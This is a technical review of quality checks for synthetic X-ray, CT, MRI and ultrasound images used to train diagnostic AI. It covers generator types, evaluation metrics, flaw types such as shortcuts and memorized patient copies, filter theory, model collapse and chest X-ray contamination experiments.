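# Quality gates for synthetic training data in medical imaging

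## What synthetic medical images are and where quality gates sit

Synthetic medical images are X-rays, CT and MRI scans, retinal photographs or tissue images produced wholly or partly by a computer program, called the generator, rather than by scanning a patient or a slide. The generator may be a generative model, which has learned from real images what such images look like, or a simulation of a scanner's physics. Developers use synthetic images mainly to train diagnostic AI, which learns from images labeled, for example, "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" how to label new ones. The diagnostic AI is called the downstream model because it comes after the generator and can pick up the generator's errors. A quality gate is a check with stated criteria that an image, a data set or a trained model must pass before it moves to the next stage.

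### Why developers want them

Real labelled images are expensive and slow to collect. The US Food and Drug Administration research page *Addressing the Limitations of Medical Data in AI* lists four obstacles: acquisition cost, safety limits, privacy restrictions and low disease prevalence. Existing archives also have few images from some patient groups. Zamzmi, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2025), in *Scorecard for synthetic medical data evaluation*, give the example of skin cancer in Black patients.

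*Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues, 2025) used 45,102 real chest X-rays from White patients and 2,452 from Asian patients for training. Its generator, RoentGen-v2, produced 97,903 synthetic images for the Asian group, about 40 times the number of real ones. These images added no new patients, so the generator had little chance to learn anything about the group that the 2,452 real images didn't show.

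Privacy is the other major motive. A hospital that is not allowed to release its scans might release generated ones instead, as long as they are not copies of the real scans.

### How generators work

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates whether an image is real or generated. Training adjusts the generator so that the discriminator misclassifies images more often, and adjusts the discriminator so that it does so less often. After training, only the generator is needed, and it makes an image in a single pass. GANs are prone to mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a narrow range of images. Deshpande, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-based anomaly detection for identifying network-induced shape artifacts*, trained a GAN on about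 10,000 Vietnamese mammograms.

To train a diffusion model, the developer adds varying amounts of random noise to real images, and the network learns to remove it. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* (2025) credits this procedure with more stable training and more varied output than a GAN's single pass. Many medical versions are "latent" diffusion models, which save memory by working on a compressed form of the image.

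Developers steer a diffusion model by conditioning it, that is, by giving it an extra input that specifies what to show. RoentGen-v2 takes text: the patient's age, race and sex, followed by the summary of a radiology report. The brain MRI generator in *Conditional Latent Diffusion for Synthetic Brain MRI in Alzheimer's Disease* takes a label, Alzheimer's or normal. At each step it predicts the noise twice, once with the label and once without, and then exaggerates the difference:

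$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\text{without}} + w\,(\varepsilon_{\text{with}} - \varepsilon_{\text{without}})$$

A larger $w$ makes the image match its label more closely but reduces variety. A third kind of input is a mask, a map that marks where each organ lies. *MAISI-v2* (2025) generates whole CT volumes from masks covering 127 types of anatomical structure. Masks and other geometric inputs are the most common choice for 3D CT. *Knowledge-Guided 3D CT Generation* (Panaccione, Lomurno and Matteucci, 2026) reports that they account for 44% of methods, compared with 28% for reference scans, 22% for text, and 6% for labels and patient attributes.

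An image can also be only partly synthetic. *Diffusion-Based Tumor Inpainting for Renal Segmentation under Clinical Data Scarcity* (2026) describes a way to add a synthetic kidney tumor to a tumor-free CT scan. The generator starts from noise only inside the tumor outline, and after every step the program restores the original scan everywhere else.

In physics simulation, the developer starts from a digital phantom, a computer model of the anatomy, and calculates what a scanner would record, so no learned image model is needed. Kahaki, Webber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fidelity*, took a detailed phantom of the head, varied the ring of arteries at the base of the brain, and simulated 1,000 CT scans with contrast agent and 1,000 without. The main advantage, as *Observer-study-based approaches to quantitatively evaluate the realism of synthetic medical images* points out, is that whoever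 built the phantom knows exactly what is in it. The disadvantage is limited variety. When Kahaki and colleagues compared their simulated scans with real ones on image intensity, the simulated scans covered only a narrow part of the real range.

### What developers do with them

Augmentation means adding synthetic images to a real training set without removing any real ones. In *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026) did this with Nano Banana, a general-purpose image generator. Their collection of carotid artery ultrasounds had few people under 45 or over 59, so they added synthetic images for those ages.

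Performance improved, but the larger size of the training set may explain the gain. Replacement controls for size by swapping real images for an equal number of synthetic ones. When Peng and colleagues replaced 240 ultrasounds this way, performance stayed about the same as with real images only. If every real image is replaced, the downstream model trains only on synthetic ones.

In pretraining, developers train the downstream model on synthetic images first, then continue its training ("fine-tuning") on real ones. *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography* (2025) uses this approach where real data are limited. Moroianu and colleagues ran it alongside real-only, synthetic-only and mixed training, so the four can be compared directly.

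Synthetic images can also be used to test a finished model. Peng and colleagues used Nano Banana to erase side markers and printed labels from real chest X-rays, to see whether a classifier had been relying on them. Its accuracy barely changed. Flaws in a test set give a false picture of an existing model's performance, rather than damaging the model itself as flaws in a training set can. Zamzmi and colleagues warn that test sets with too little real-world variety lead to overconfidence.

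### The measures

Suppose 1,000 people have a chest X-ray and 100 of them have pneumonia. A model flags 80 of those 100, and also 90 of the 900 without pneumonia. Its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it flags, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag, is 810 out of 900, or 90%. Both figures depend on the score threshold for flagging a case. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity.

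AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. If two diseased patients score 0.9 and 0.4 and three healthy ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the diseased patient has the higher score in five of the six diseased-healthy pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

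AUROC depends only on ranking, so halving every score leaves it unchanged, even though a patient's stated risk of 40% would drop to 20%. Calibration measures how well stated risks match actual disease rates. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% risk have the disease. Peng and colleagues found that models trained on synthetic and on real images had similar AUROCs but different calibration. The synthetic-trained models were better calibrated for pneumonia and kidney stones but tended to overstate risk on other tasks.

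For models that outline a tumor or an organ, the usual measure is Dice overlap, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. If a radiologist marks 100 pixels, the model marks 80, and 60 are in both, Dice is 120/180, or 0.67.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) scores the generated images themselves, as a set. A neural network called Inception, normally one trained on everyday photographs, turns each image into a list of numbers. FID then compares the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ (the spread of those numbers and how they vary together) of the real set $r$ and the generated set $g$:

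$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

With a single number per image, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the real images have mean 5 and standard deviation 2, and the generated ones have mean 6 and standard deviation 1, the result is 1 + 1 = 2. A lower score means the generated images are closer to the real ones. Deshpande and colleagues report scores of 22 and 43 for two sets of synthetic mammograms. Both are within the usual range for such images, although each set contains visibly deformed breasts, because a few bad images can have little effect on an average over thousands.

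### Six kinds of flaw

A visible artifact is a mark left by the generator that anyone could spot. Nano Banana's images carry a watermark, and most of its chest X-rays extended well beyond the chest. Peng and colleagues trained one model on the raw images and another on cropped ones, then tested both on real X-rays from an outside collection. The model trained on raw images reached an AUROC of 0.643, and the one trained on cropped images reached 0.792. On a second collection, the gap was much smaller (0.865 against 0.877). Cropping removed both the watermark and the surplus field of view, so the watermark's share of the harm is unknown.

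Impossible anatomy can appear in an image that otherwise looks excellent. Zamzmi and colleagues show mammograms with several nipple-like structures and chest X-rays with pacemakers in places where surgeons would not implant them, though all these images score well on FID and similar measures. In subtler cases, every part is plausible but the parts contradict one another. An expert who reviewed Nano Banana's Doppler ultrasounds for Peng and colleagues found arteries whose visible narrowing did not match the blood flow displayed beside it.

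Label mismatch means that an image does not show the disease its label names, or shows one that the label omits. Schuit, Parra and Besa (2025), in *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays*, asked three radiologists whether chest X-rays matched their labels. The radiologists agreed with the label "lung opacity" for 7% of GAN images, 27% of diffusion images and only 42% of real images. The low figure for real images suggests that the small 256-pixel format made the label harder to confirm, so the gap between real and synthetic images is more informative than the percentages alone.

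When rare cases are missing, the problem is harder to notice because nothing in any one image is wrong. Dombrowski and Kainz (2026), in *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging*, planted small artificial features in a few training images and looked for them in the images that diffusion models then produced. The models either dropped the feature or reproduced the entire training image containing it, and never placed it in a new image. If real rare findings behave like the planted ones, a generator is a poor source of new examples of the diseases for which developers most want them.

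The second of those outcomes, a copied training patient, is a flaw of its own. Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models*, count an image as a copy if it preserves the anatomy that could identify the person, even if the image is shifted, noisier or differently lit. Copies are common. Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, trained latent diffusion models on four data sets and found that, on average, 68.7% of the synthetic images were copies and 37.2% of the training images had been memorized. The highest share of copies, 91.7%, came from a model trained on only 242 heart CT volumes. Copies breach privacy and add little to a training set that already holds the original.

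A generator fingerprint is a faint statistical pattern that software can detect but people usually miss. In Schuit and colleagues' study, radiologists who saw a real and a synthetic X-ray side by side identified the synthetic one in 50.4% of the cases they answered, about the rate expected from guessing. In *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues (2026) built an origin detector, a classifier that estimates whether an image is real or generated. It separated real X-rays from those made by a generator absent from its training with an AUROC of 0.987. The detector may rely partly on features specific to one hospital archive, because it also flagged 59.4% of the real X-rays from a second archive as synthetic. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) treats an AUROC near 0.5 on the same kind of test as strong evidence that the generator left no detectable trace,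 although this result shows only that one classifier found none. A fingerprint does no harm by itself, but if most images with a given label are synthetic, it can become a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label but is unrelated to the disease.

### Five places for a gate

The first gate covers the source data and the generator, before any synthetic image exists. Zamzmi and colleagues' scorecard template has fields for the hospitals and scanners behind the source images, who labelled them, how the generator works and its known limits. This gate also covers training choices. Dar and colleagues found that small training sets and overlong training both increase copying, so developers can reduce it before they generate any images.

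This is also the place to establish whether an image records a real patient, separately from whether it is good enough to train on. Shahriyar and colleagues note that the same generated X-ray is harmless as declared training data but unsupported evidence when someone submits it as a clinical record. Of 5,000 generated X-rays in their test, 152 passed both an automated quality check and the origin detector. Only a provenance record, which is documentation kept separate from the pixels, can support the claim that an examination took place.

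Some gates accept or reject images one at a time. RoentGen-v2's pipeline ran each X-ray through classifiers for sex, race and age, and kept it only if all three results matched the prompt. Moroianu and colleagues retried failed prompts up to three times, then discarded the 58,558 of 623,712 (9.4%) that still failed, nearly all because of a mismatch on race. The race classifier errs on about 5% of real X-rays, so some of those discards may be false rejections of sound images. The check did not cover disease, so an X-ray labelled "pneumonia" with clear lungs could have passed. Deshpande and colleagues' gate checks anatomy instead. It traces the outline of the breast and gives a poor score to shapes unlike those in patient images.

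Some flaws, such as missing rare cases, show up only in the whole set of images. The toolkit that Kahaki and colleagues built at the FDA measures how well the synthetic set's features match the real ones, how much of the real range they cover, and what share of images break at least one stated anatomical rule. Its developers decline to set universal pass marks, arguing that the right mark depends on the type of scan and the intended use. The toolkit can therefore serve as a gate only after a user sets a pass mark.

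A gate can judge the trained downstream model by its results, provided that the test images are real. Peng and colleagues' pneumonia model scored an AUROC of 0.994 on held-out synthetic X-rays, but 0.877 and 0.792 on two real collections. A gate that relied on the synthetic test would have passed the model as nearly perfect. One real collection may not be enough either. Their model for retinal detachment, also trained on synthetic images alone, scored 0.963 on a public data set and 0.663 on a private one. External test sets, which contain real images from hospitals that supplied no training data, are therefore valuable, and it is better to use several.

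The last position for a gate is the deployed device, where it would compare the device's output with confirmed diagnoses and trigger a review if, say, sensitivity fell below a stated floor. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a feedback loop from deployment back to data creation but does not test it. Such a loop would depend on records from the first gate, because nobody can trace a clinical error to a synthetic image without knowing which training images were synthetic.

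## Theory: how a flaw in a generated image becomes a diagnostic error

A diagnostic model learns whatever connects the images in its training set to their labels, whether or not the connection has anything to do with disease. Suppose a share $p$ of the training set is synthetic. The model then learns from a mixture of two distributions, each of which gives the frequency of every pairing of image and label:

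$$T = (1-p)\,P + p\,G$$

Here $P$ describes real patients and $G$ describes the generator's output. If $G$ were identical to $P$, a synthetic image would be as useful as one from a new patient. In practice $G$ can differ from $P$ in four ways that harm the downstream model. It can carry wrong labels (label mismatch), leave out some kinds of image (lost rare cases), produce the rest in the wrong proportions (bias), or leave a trace that real images lack (shortcuts).

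### Label mismatch

Synthetic images that don't match their labels act as label noise. Suppose a training set has 900 real X-rays with clear lungs, labelled "healthy", and 100 synthetic ones that also show clear lungs but are labelled "pneumonia". A model that fits these data well gives every patient with clear lungs a 10% risk of pneumonia. If it flags only patients with a risk above 50%, its decisions don't change, though its calibration is wrong. Decisions flip when wrong labels outnumber right ones among images that look alike. This is fairly unlikely for common findings, but if a rare lesion has only 50 correctly labelled examples, 60 synthetic images that show it under the label "healthy" are enough to flip the decision.

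One reason generators make such images is that some are trained to produce output that resembles a set of example images as a whole. *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (Cohen, Luck and Honari, 2018) tested networks that convert one type of brain MRI (FLAIR) into another (T1). Half the source scans showed a tumor, while the share of tumor scans among the T1 examples ranged from 0% to 100% across 11 versions of the experiment. One of the networks was a CycleGAN, which is trained in this way on unpaired scans. It erased tumors when the T1 examples had none and added them to healthy brains when every example had one.

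A set of converted scans can resemble a set of real scans even if individual scans show the wrong lesions for the patient. To guard against this, CycleGAN uses a second network that must recover the original scan from the converted one. This can fail because the first network can imperceptibly encode the information needed for recovery in the converted image. A simpler method that compared each output pixel by pixel with the same patient's true T1 scan was the least biased. The rates are approximate because the scans were simulated and the classifier that counted tumors was only 80% accurate.

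Cohen and colleagues warned against showing converted scans to doctors but did not mean to discourage their use in augmentation. The same error still matters in augmentation, though, if a developer copies the label "tumor" from the original scan to a converted one that no longer shows the tumor. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, repeats the warning for GANs that convert one kind of image into another. Deshpande and colleagues similarly explain that artifacts in newer generators can arise when training favors matching the overall distribution over the details of each image.

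### Lost rare cases

If a generator is trained on 2,000 scans, there is a 67% chance that its training set contains no example of a finding that occurs in one patient in 5,000. Even when the set does contain a finding, the generator may produce it in its textbook form. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) concludes from tests with classifiers that generated images tend to be simplified, typical examples of their class rather than hard cases near the boundary between classes.

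In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) isolated the problem of coverage by assuming that every label is correct. They proved that a sufficiently flexible classifier can be nearly perfect on synthetic images and as wrong as possible on the real images that the generator does not cover. This can happen even if the synthetic and real distributions are very close by a standard measure of distance, and no amount of synthetic test data can reveal the failure.

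To show that a classifier can do well on synthetic images and fail on real ones, they used four current image generators to recreate photographs of big cats and bears, then trained a classifier on correctly labelled synthetic images and real images with inverted labels. Its error was at most 0.5% on synthetic images and reached 99.25% on real ones. Nobody would train a model this way by accident, and when Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 ordinary networks on synthetic images alone, those with lower error on synthetic images also tended to have lower error on real ones. A good result on synthetic test images is therefore some evidence, but not a guarantee, of good performance on real images.

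If a model's output changes only gradually as the image changes, its extra error is guaranteed to be at most the chance that a real image lies too far from every synthetic image the model classifies correctly. The requirement of gradual change suits medical images poorly, because a small nodule alters few pixels but changes the correct label.

### Inherited and amplified bias

Suppose 70% of the pneumonia X-rays in a hospital's archive come from portable bedside scanners, which staff use for the sickest patients. A faithful generator reproduces that share, and the downstream model learns the association between scanner and disease. A less faithful one might raise the share to 85%, amplifying the bias. Because FID measures agreement with the archive, it would not penalize the faithful generator.

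Generators can also introduce a skew of their own. Deshpande and colleagues compared breast size in two sets of synthetic mammograms with the patient images they were based on. Both sets overrepresented large breasts and included some larger than any in the patient data.

Conditioning lets a developer correct the proportions of patient groups. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) reports that synthetic CT slices could replace labelled slices from minority patients at a ratio of 100 to 1 without loss of accuracy or fairness. The result comes from one generator and one data set. As with RoentGen-v2, conditioning changes how often a group appears but adds no new patients.

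### Shortcuts

A shortcut can arise even if every synthetic image is anatomically perfect and correctly labelled. For example, a training set might contain 9,000 real healthy images, 100 real diseased ones and 900 synthetic diseased ones that all carry a generator fingerprint. The rule "fingerprint means disease" would find 900 of the 1,000 diseased images and raise no false alarms, giving a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 100% and an AUROC of 0.95 (counting ties as half). A test set drawn at random from the same pool would give about the same figures. Images of real patients have no fingerprint, so in a hospital the rule would miss every diseased patient and its AUROC would be 0.5.

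A network could also learn signs of the disease, but training does little to push it toward them, since the shortcut already classifies 99% of the training images correctly. Raja Babu, Sathish and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Synthetic Simplicity* by training a network on two standard ultrasound views of the heart, with 400 images of each. When every two-chamber image was real and every four-chamber image synthetic, the network classified those combinations well, but its accuracy on real four-chamber images was close to zero. When each view was about half real and half synthetic, accuracy was stable.

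Generating both classes weakens the cue because the fingerprint then appears on healthy images too. How much it weakens depends on the numbers:

| Training set | Diseased images that are synthetic | Healthy images that are synthetic | Disease rate with fingerprint | Disease rate without fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 real healthy, 100 real and 900 synthetic diseased | 90% | 0% | 100% | 1.1% |
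| The same plus 900 synthetic healthy | 90% | 9% | 50% | 1.1% |
| The same plus 81,000 synthetic healthy | 90% | 90% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 100 real and 900 synthetic of each class | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |

The fingerprint is useless as a cue only when synthetic images make up the same share of both classes. Adding equal numbers of them to each class, as in the second row, does not achieve this. But if the shares are equal and all the real images are kept, disease remains as rare as it was in the real set, so augmentation has not fixed the imbalance that prompted it. To fix both problems, the developer must discard most of the real healthy images, as in the last row, or give them less weight in training. The fingerprint must also be the same in both classes. If one generator makes the diseased images and another makes the healthy ones, the network can learn to tell the generators apart.

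### Why more synthetic images cannot remove bias

Statisticians divide a model's error into variance and bias. Variance comes from which images happened to be in the training set, and it shrinks as the set grows. Bias arises when all the images skew the model in the same direction, so adding more images of the same kind can't cancel it out.

Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, worked this out for a simple model that predicts a number from an image's features. Say the true slope relating feature to outcome is 1.0 in real data and 1.4 in synthetic data. A model trained on an even mixture settles at 1.2, however many examples it gets. In general, if $\delta$ is the difference between the real and synthetic relationships, the error on real data falls to a floor and stays there:

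$$\text{error floor} \sim p^2\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

Halving the synthetic share $p$ cuts the floor to a quarter. Adding synthetic images to a fixed number of real ones raises $p$ and therefore the floor.

The floor disappears if the model trains on synthetic data first and real data afterwards, and the amount of real data keeps growing. The synthetic stage then affects only the starting point, which the real data gradually correct. Li and Zou show that, when real data are limited, this order beats real-only training exactly when the synthetic stage gives the model a better starting point. This is a theoretical argument for pretraining on synthetic images rather than mixing them with real ones, but it covers only errors in the relationship between image and label, because the analysis assumes that real and synthetic images otherwise look the same.

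The trade-off also implies a best amount of synthetic data. In *Beyond Real Data*, Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025) derived a U-shaped curve in which test error first falls as synthetic images reduce variance, then rises as the bias they add outweighs that benefit. They report the same pattern in brain MRI from patients with multiple sclerosis. Where their theory gives an explicit formula, the best number of synthetic images grows roughly as the number of real images to the power 0.75 to 0.78. By this formula, a hospital with ten times as many real scans would do best with only about six times as many synthetic ones.

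Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, give an upper limit on the extra error of a classifier trained on $n$ images in total. Two of its terms, in simplified form, are:

$$2p\,d(P,G) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\epsilon)}{n}}$$

The limit holds with probability $1-\epsilon$. The distance $d$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $G$ give to any event. If 3% of real images show a finding that the generator never produces, $d$ is at least 0.03, and so is the first term when half the training set is synthetic. Extra images can lower the second term by at most about $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of real images, which is 0.1 for 100 real images and 0.01 for 10,000. The same generator could therefore help a hospital with 100 real images but harm one with 10,000. These figures are orders of magnitude, because the formula gives an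 upper limit on the error, not an estimate of it.

Kua and Song's experiments are loosely consistent with this account. On blood-cell images, the two generators whose output was closest to real images, according to their classifiers, almost always improved accuracy, and two others made little difference. On skin-lesion images, where the rarest class had 72 training examples, three of four types of classifier mostly lost accuracy even with the better generators. Across the six data sets, most of the largest gains came from using only ordinary augmentation, which alters real images by steps such as cropping and flipping.

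### A filter as an imperfect test

A quality filter looks like a remedy for bias, since it removes bad images before training. It works like a medical test, with a sensitivity for defects and a rate of false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 synthetic images are defective. A filter that catches 90% of the defects and wrongly drops 10% of the sound images leaves 100 defective and 8,100 sound ones, so 1.2% of what remains is defective. If the defect is subtle and the filter catches only 20% of cases, 800 defective images remain among 8,900, or 9.0%. The filter has then discarded 1,100 images, 900 of them sound, and barely changed the defect rate. In general, if a share $d$ of the images is defective, and the filter catches a share $c$ of defects and drops a share $f$ of sound images, the share still defective is:

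$$d' = \frac{d\,(1-c)}{d\,(1-c) + (1-d)(1-f)}$$

A filter with $c = f$ does no better than discarding images at random.

False rejections can also do harm. Suppose 180 of the 9,000 sound images show a disease in an unusual form, and the filter, which favors typical images, drops 108 of them. The overall false rejection rate could still be 10%, but the unusual form would fall from 2% of the sound images to 0.9% of those kept. The filter then reduces label mismatch but worsens the loss of rare cases. *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026) warns that images that look typical to a general-purpose network are not necessarily the ones that help the classifier.

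A second filter helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it has the same error rates as the 90% filter and its errors are independent, it catches 90 of the 100 defects left among the 8,200 remaining images and drops 810 sound images, so the defect rate falls from 1.2% to 0.14%. If it misses the same defects as the first filter, it removes none of the 100 but still drops 810 sound images, so the defect rate rises to 1.35%.

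### Model collapse

If the output of a generator trained on real images enters the archives that developers use to train the next generator, errors can build up. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In early collapse, a model loses rare cases, and in late collapse its output varies little and bears little resemblance to the original data. Mode collapse in GANs is a separate problem that can occur without this loop.

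Synthetic data loses variety over successive generations mainly because of sampling. If a finding occurs once in 1,000 images and each generation trains on 1,000 images, there is a 37% chance that the first synthetic set contains no example. A generator trained only on that set cannot bring the finding back. Every generation carries the same risk, so rare findings vanish first and, in the simplest model, only one kind of image eventually remains. Shumailov and colleagues proved a similar result for bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, whose spread shrinks to zero over the generations if the sample size is fixed. Limits on what a network can represent and flaws in how it learns can add to this loss of variety.

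The proofs assume that each model trains only on the output of the one before. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data in an experiment with a language model, performance declined only slightly. According to *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2025 that the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions and may be lower in realistic training. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites several studies in which developers avoided complete collapse by keeping old real and synthetic data instead of replacing it.

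Avoiding complete collapse is not enough for a diagnostic archive, because a rare finding could disappear long before the images as a whole look degraded. The theory is therefore relevant to medicine mainly as an argument for keeping real scans and recording which images are synthetic. It has little relevance to a developer who trains one generator once, on real scans. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) have since measured collapse in medical data (*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*).

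### Training on verified synthetic data

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, asked how good a filter has to be. In their model the inputs are real and an AI system supplies the labels, a share $e$ of which are wrong. A verifier, which plays the role of a quality filter, keeps each correctly labelled example with probability $\phi$ and each wrongly labelled one with probability $\psi$. Right labels outnumber wrong ones after filtering if $(1-e)\phi > e\psi$, which means that $e$ must be below a breakdown point:

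$$e^* = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

With unlimited data, a simple linear classifier trained on the surviving examples matches the best possible classifier if the defect rate $e$ is below the breakdown point $e^*$, and makes the opposite prediction in every case if $e$ is above it. Without a filter, the breakdown point is 50%. The filter described above keeps 90% of sound images and 10% of defective ones, which raises the breakdown point to 90%. It keeps 80% of images with the subtle defect, for which the breakdown point is 53%. By this standard, a defect rate of 10% is harmless in all three cases.

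That optimism depends on the assumptions, and experiments by Feng and colleagues show some of its limits. In a simulation with finite data and a weak verifier, training on about 10,000 selected examples gave better results than training on more. They also had language models select news summaries written by Llama-2. Llama-3 was a worse selector than Llama-2 itself, even though it writes better summaries. In the theory, too, a verifier's value depends on both its accuracy and how its judgment relates to the generator's.

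*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that errors come from the generator's inaccuracy rather than from random wrong labels, and it allows the verifier to be biased. In its linear model, one round of filtering and retraining reduces variance but adds some of the verifier's bias. Over many rounds, the retrained model converges to the verifier's estimate, whether or not that estimate is correct, and it converges faster when the verifier is stricter.

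Yi and colleagues tried the procedure on handwritten digits with a generator trained on 500 real images, retraining it 40 times on the 10% of its output that the verifier rated most realistic. Its FID improved to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. But the verifier had been trained on those 60,000 images, so the improvement drew on real data that had not been used to train the generator. With weaker verifiers, the generator stopped improving early or got worse. They also note that their verifier rejected a disproportionate number of the digit forms that were hard for the generator to produce.

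### Where the assumptions fail in medicine

The most important assumption is that a filter's errors are independent of the generator's. Developers often train both on the same scans, because those are the scans they have. If a finding is rare in those scans, the generator draws it badly and the filter can't judge it. The filter may then catch 90% of defects overall but almost none in that finding. For example, 10% of all labels might be wrong, but 60% for one unusual tumor. If the filter keeps 80% of those errors, the tumor is past the 53% breakdown point, and a model could learn the wrong label for it while still scoring well overall.

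Retries make the dependence worse because each additional attempt selects the surviving images more strongly for their ability to pass the filter. Moroianu and colleagues' pipeline, for example, generated a new image up to three times when one failed its demographic check. If a generator always gets a prompt wrong and the filter misses 10% of such errors, the chance that a defective image gets through within four attempts (the original and three retries) is 34%.

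Feng and colleagues' formula also covers only wrong labels, not fingerprints, missing diseases or a skewed mix of patients. A model can therefore learn a shortcut from a training set that is far below the breakdown point. The formula also predicts perfect accuracy only with unlimited data, including enough examples of every finding, and developers turn to synthetic images because they lack those examples.

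Verification works best when something outside the generator can show whether an example is correct. A computer program can be run, and a calculation can be checked. For a real scan, a biopsy or the later course of the illness may confirm the label. A scan produced entirely by a generative model has no corresponding patient, so a filter can only check whether the image looks like the disease. Physics simulations are an exception because their makers know what the phantom contains.

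## Contamination experiments: training on flawed synthetic data

In a contamination experiment, researchers put a known flaw into the training data, keep everything else the same, and measure how the resulting model changes. In the largest medical example, He and colleagues trained image generators on the output of earlier generators to see whether model collapse occurs in medical data.

### Four generations of chest X-rays

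The experiment started with a diffusion model trained on 5,534 real chest X-rays, shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels. That model produced 5,534 synthetic X-rays, which became the only training data for the next model. The process continued until generation 4 with the same settings.

FID rose from 22.9 in generation 1 to 51.3, 78.8 and then 115.9, and the images lost tissue contrast and clear anatomical boundaries. To count diseases in the synthetic images, He and colleagues used a classifier trained on real X-rays. The most common findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion), stayed at about the same level. Pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus) had declined markedly by generation 4, and lung opacity became increasingly rare. Theory predicts that rarer findings disappear first, but part of the measured decline may be classifier error,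 since a blurred patch of pneumonia is harder to detect than an enlarged heart.

The mix of patients changed too. The male share rose from 53% to about 70%, and ages narrowed toward 60. These figures are also estimates, because a generated image has no patient record to check. The generator used no conditioning, so nothing kept women or rare diseases at their original share.

Some of the paper's results conflict. The FID for generation 4 is 115.9 in one passage, 98.2 in another and about 192 in a third, which comes from a smaller experiment with 500 images per generation. The first two may differ because the methods describe FID calculations with both 5,534 and 1,384 images, and FID depends on sample size. The abstract lists effusions among the findings that vanish from synthetic content, but the image results describe them as stable. The FID trend has the same direction throughout, so the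 conflicts cast more doubt on the size of the decline in image quality than on whether it occurred.

### Classifiers trained on the generated images

He and colleagues trained one set of classifiers on 5,000 real X-rays and another on 5,000 synthetic ones, and tested both on the same 500 real X-rays. Training on synthetic images reduced AUROC by 0.13 for lung lesions and by 0.08 for both pleural effusion and fractures. They estimate that losses of this size lower sensitivity by about 5–10% at the same specificity.

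A test set of 500 images is small for rare findings. If 15 of them showed a fracture, an AUROC of 0.70 would have a standard error of about 0.08, as large as the reported loss. The cause of the loss is also uncertain. He and colleagues do not state which generation supplied the synthetic images, so the loss may reflect one round of generation or several. Because the generator took no labels, a classifier presumably had to label its output, which could have added label mismatch to any flaws in the images.

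In a second test, they compared training on 1,000 real images with training on the same 1,000 plus 4,000 synthetic ones. Results improved slightly for some conditions and got worse for others, with no clear pattern. The enlarged set was 80% synthetic. In Li and Zou's linear model, the error floor at that proportion is 64% as high as with all-synthetic training. The lack of a consistent gain therefore fits the theory, but it provides little evidence about smaller proportions of synthetic images.

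A separate experiment tested software that writes radiology reports. Each generation trained on the same 9,781 real X-rays, but with reports written by the previous model. The share of reports that stated "no acute findings" despite a serious abnormality rose from 13.3% to 40.3% by generation 4, so using real images did not protect the model from bad training text. Here too, some results are hard to reconcile. In one analysis, the detection rate for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) fell from 82% to 30%. In another, the final model reported pneumothorax in 95% of all images and also classified 95% of them as normal.

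### Three remedies

He et al. tried three ways to slow the decline. Mixing real images back in at each generation worked best, if there were enough of them. They measured the shift in patients' ages as the average number of years ages would have to move to restore the original distribution. The shift was 10.3 years with no real images and 10.5 with 25% real images, so that amount did not help, but it fell to 8.6 with 50% and 7.6 with 75%. The male share came closest to its original value with 50% real images (52.6%) and did not improve steadily as the proportion of real images rose.

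Producing more synthetic images barely helped. A loop that used 500 images in every generation ended with an FID of about 192, while one that grew from 1,000 to 2,500 images ended with an FID of about 172. Both were 74.2% male, as one would expect of bias, which generating more samples does not remove.

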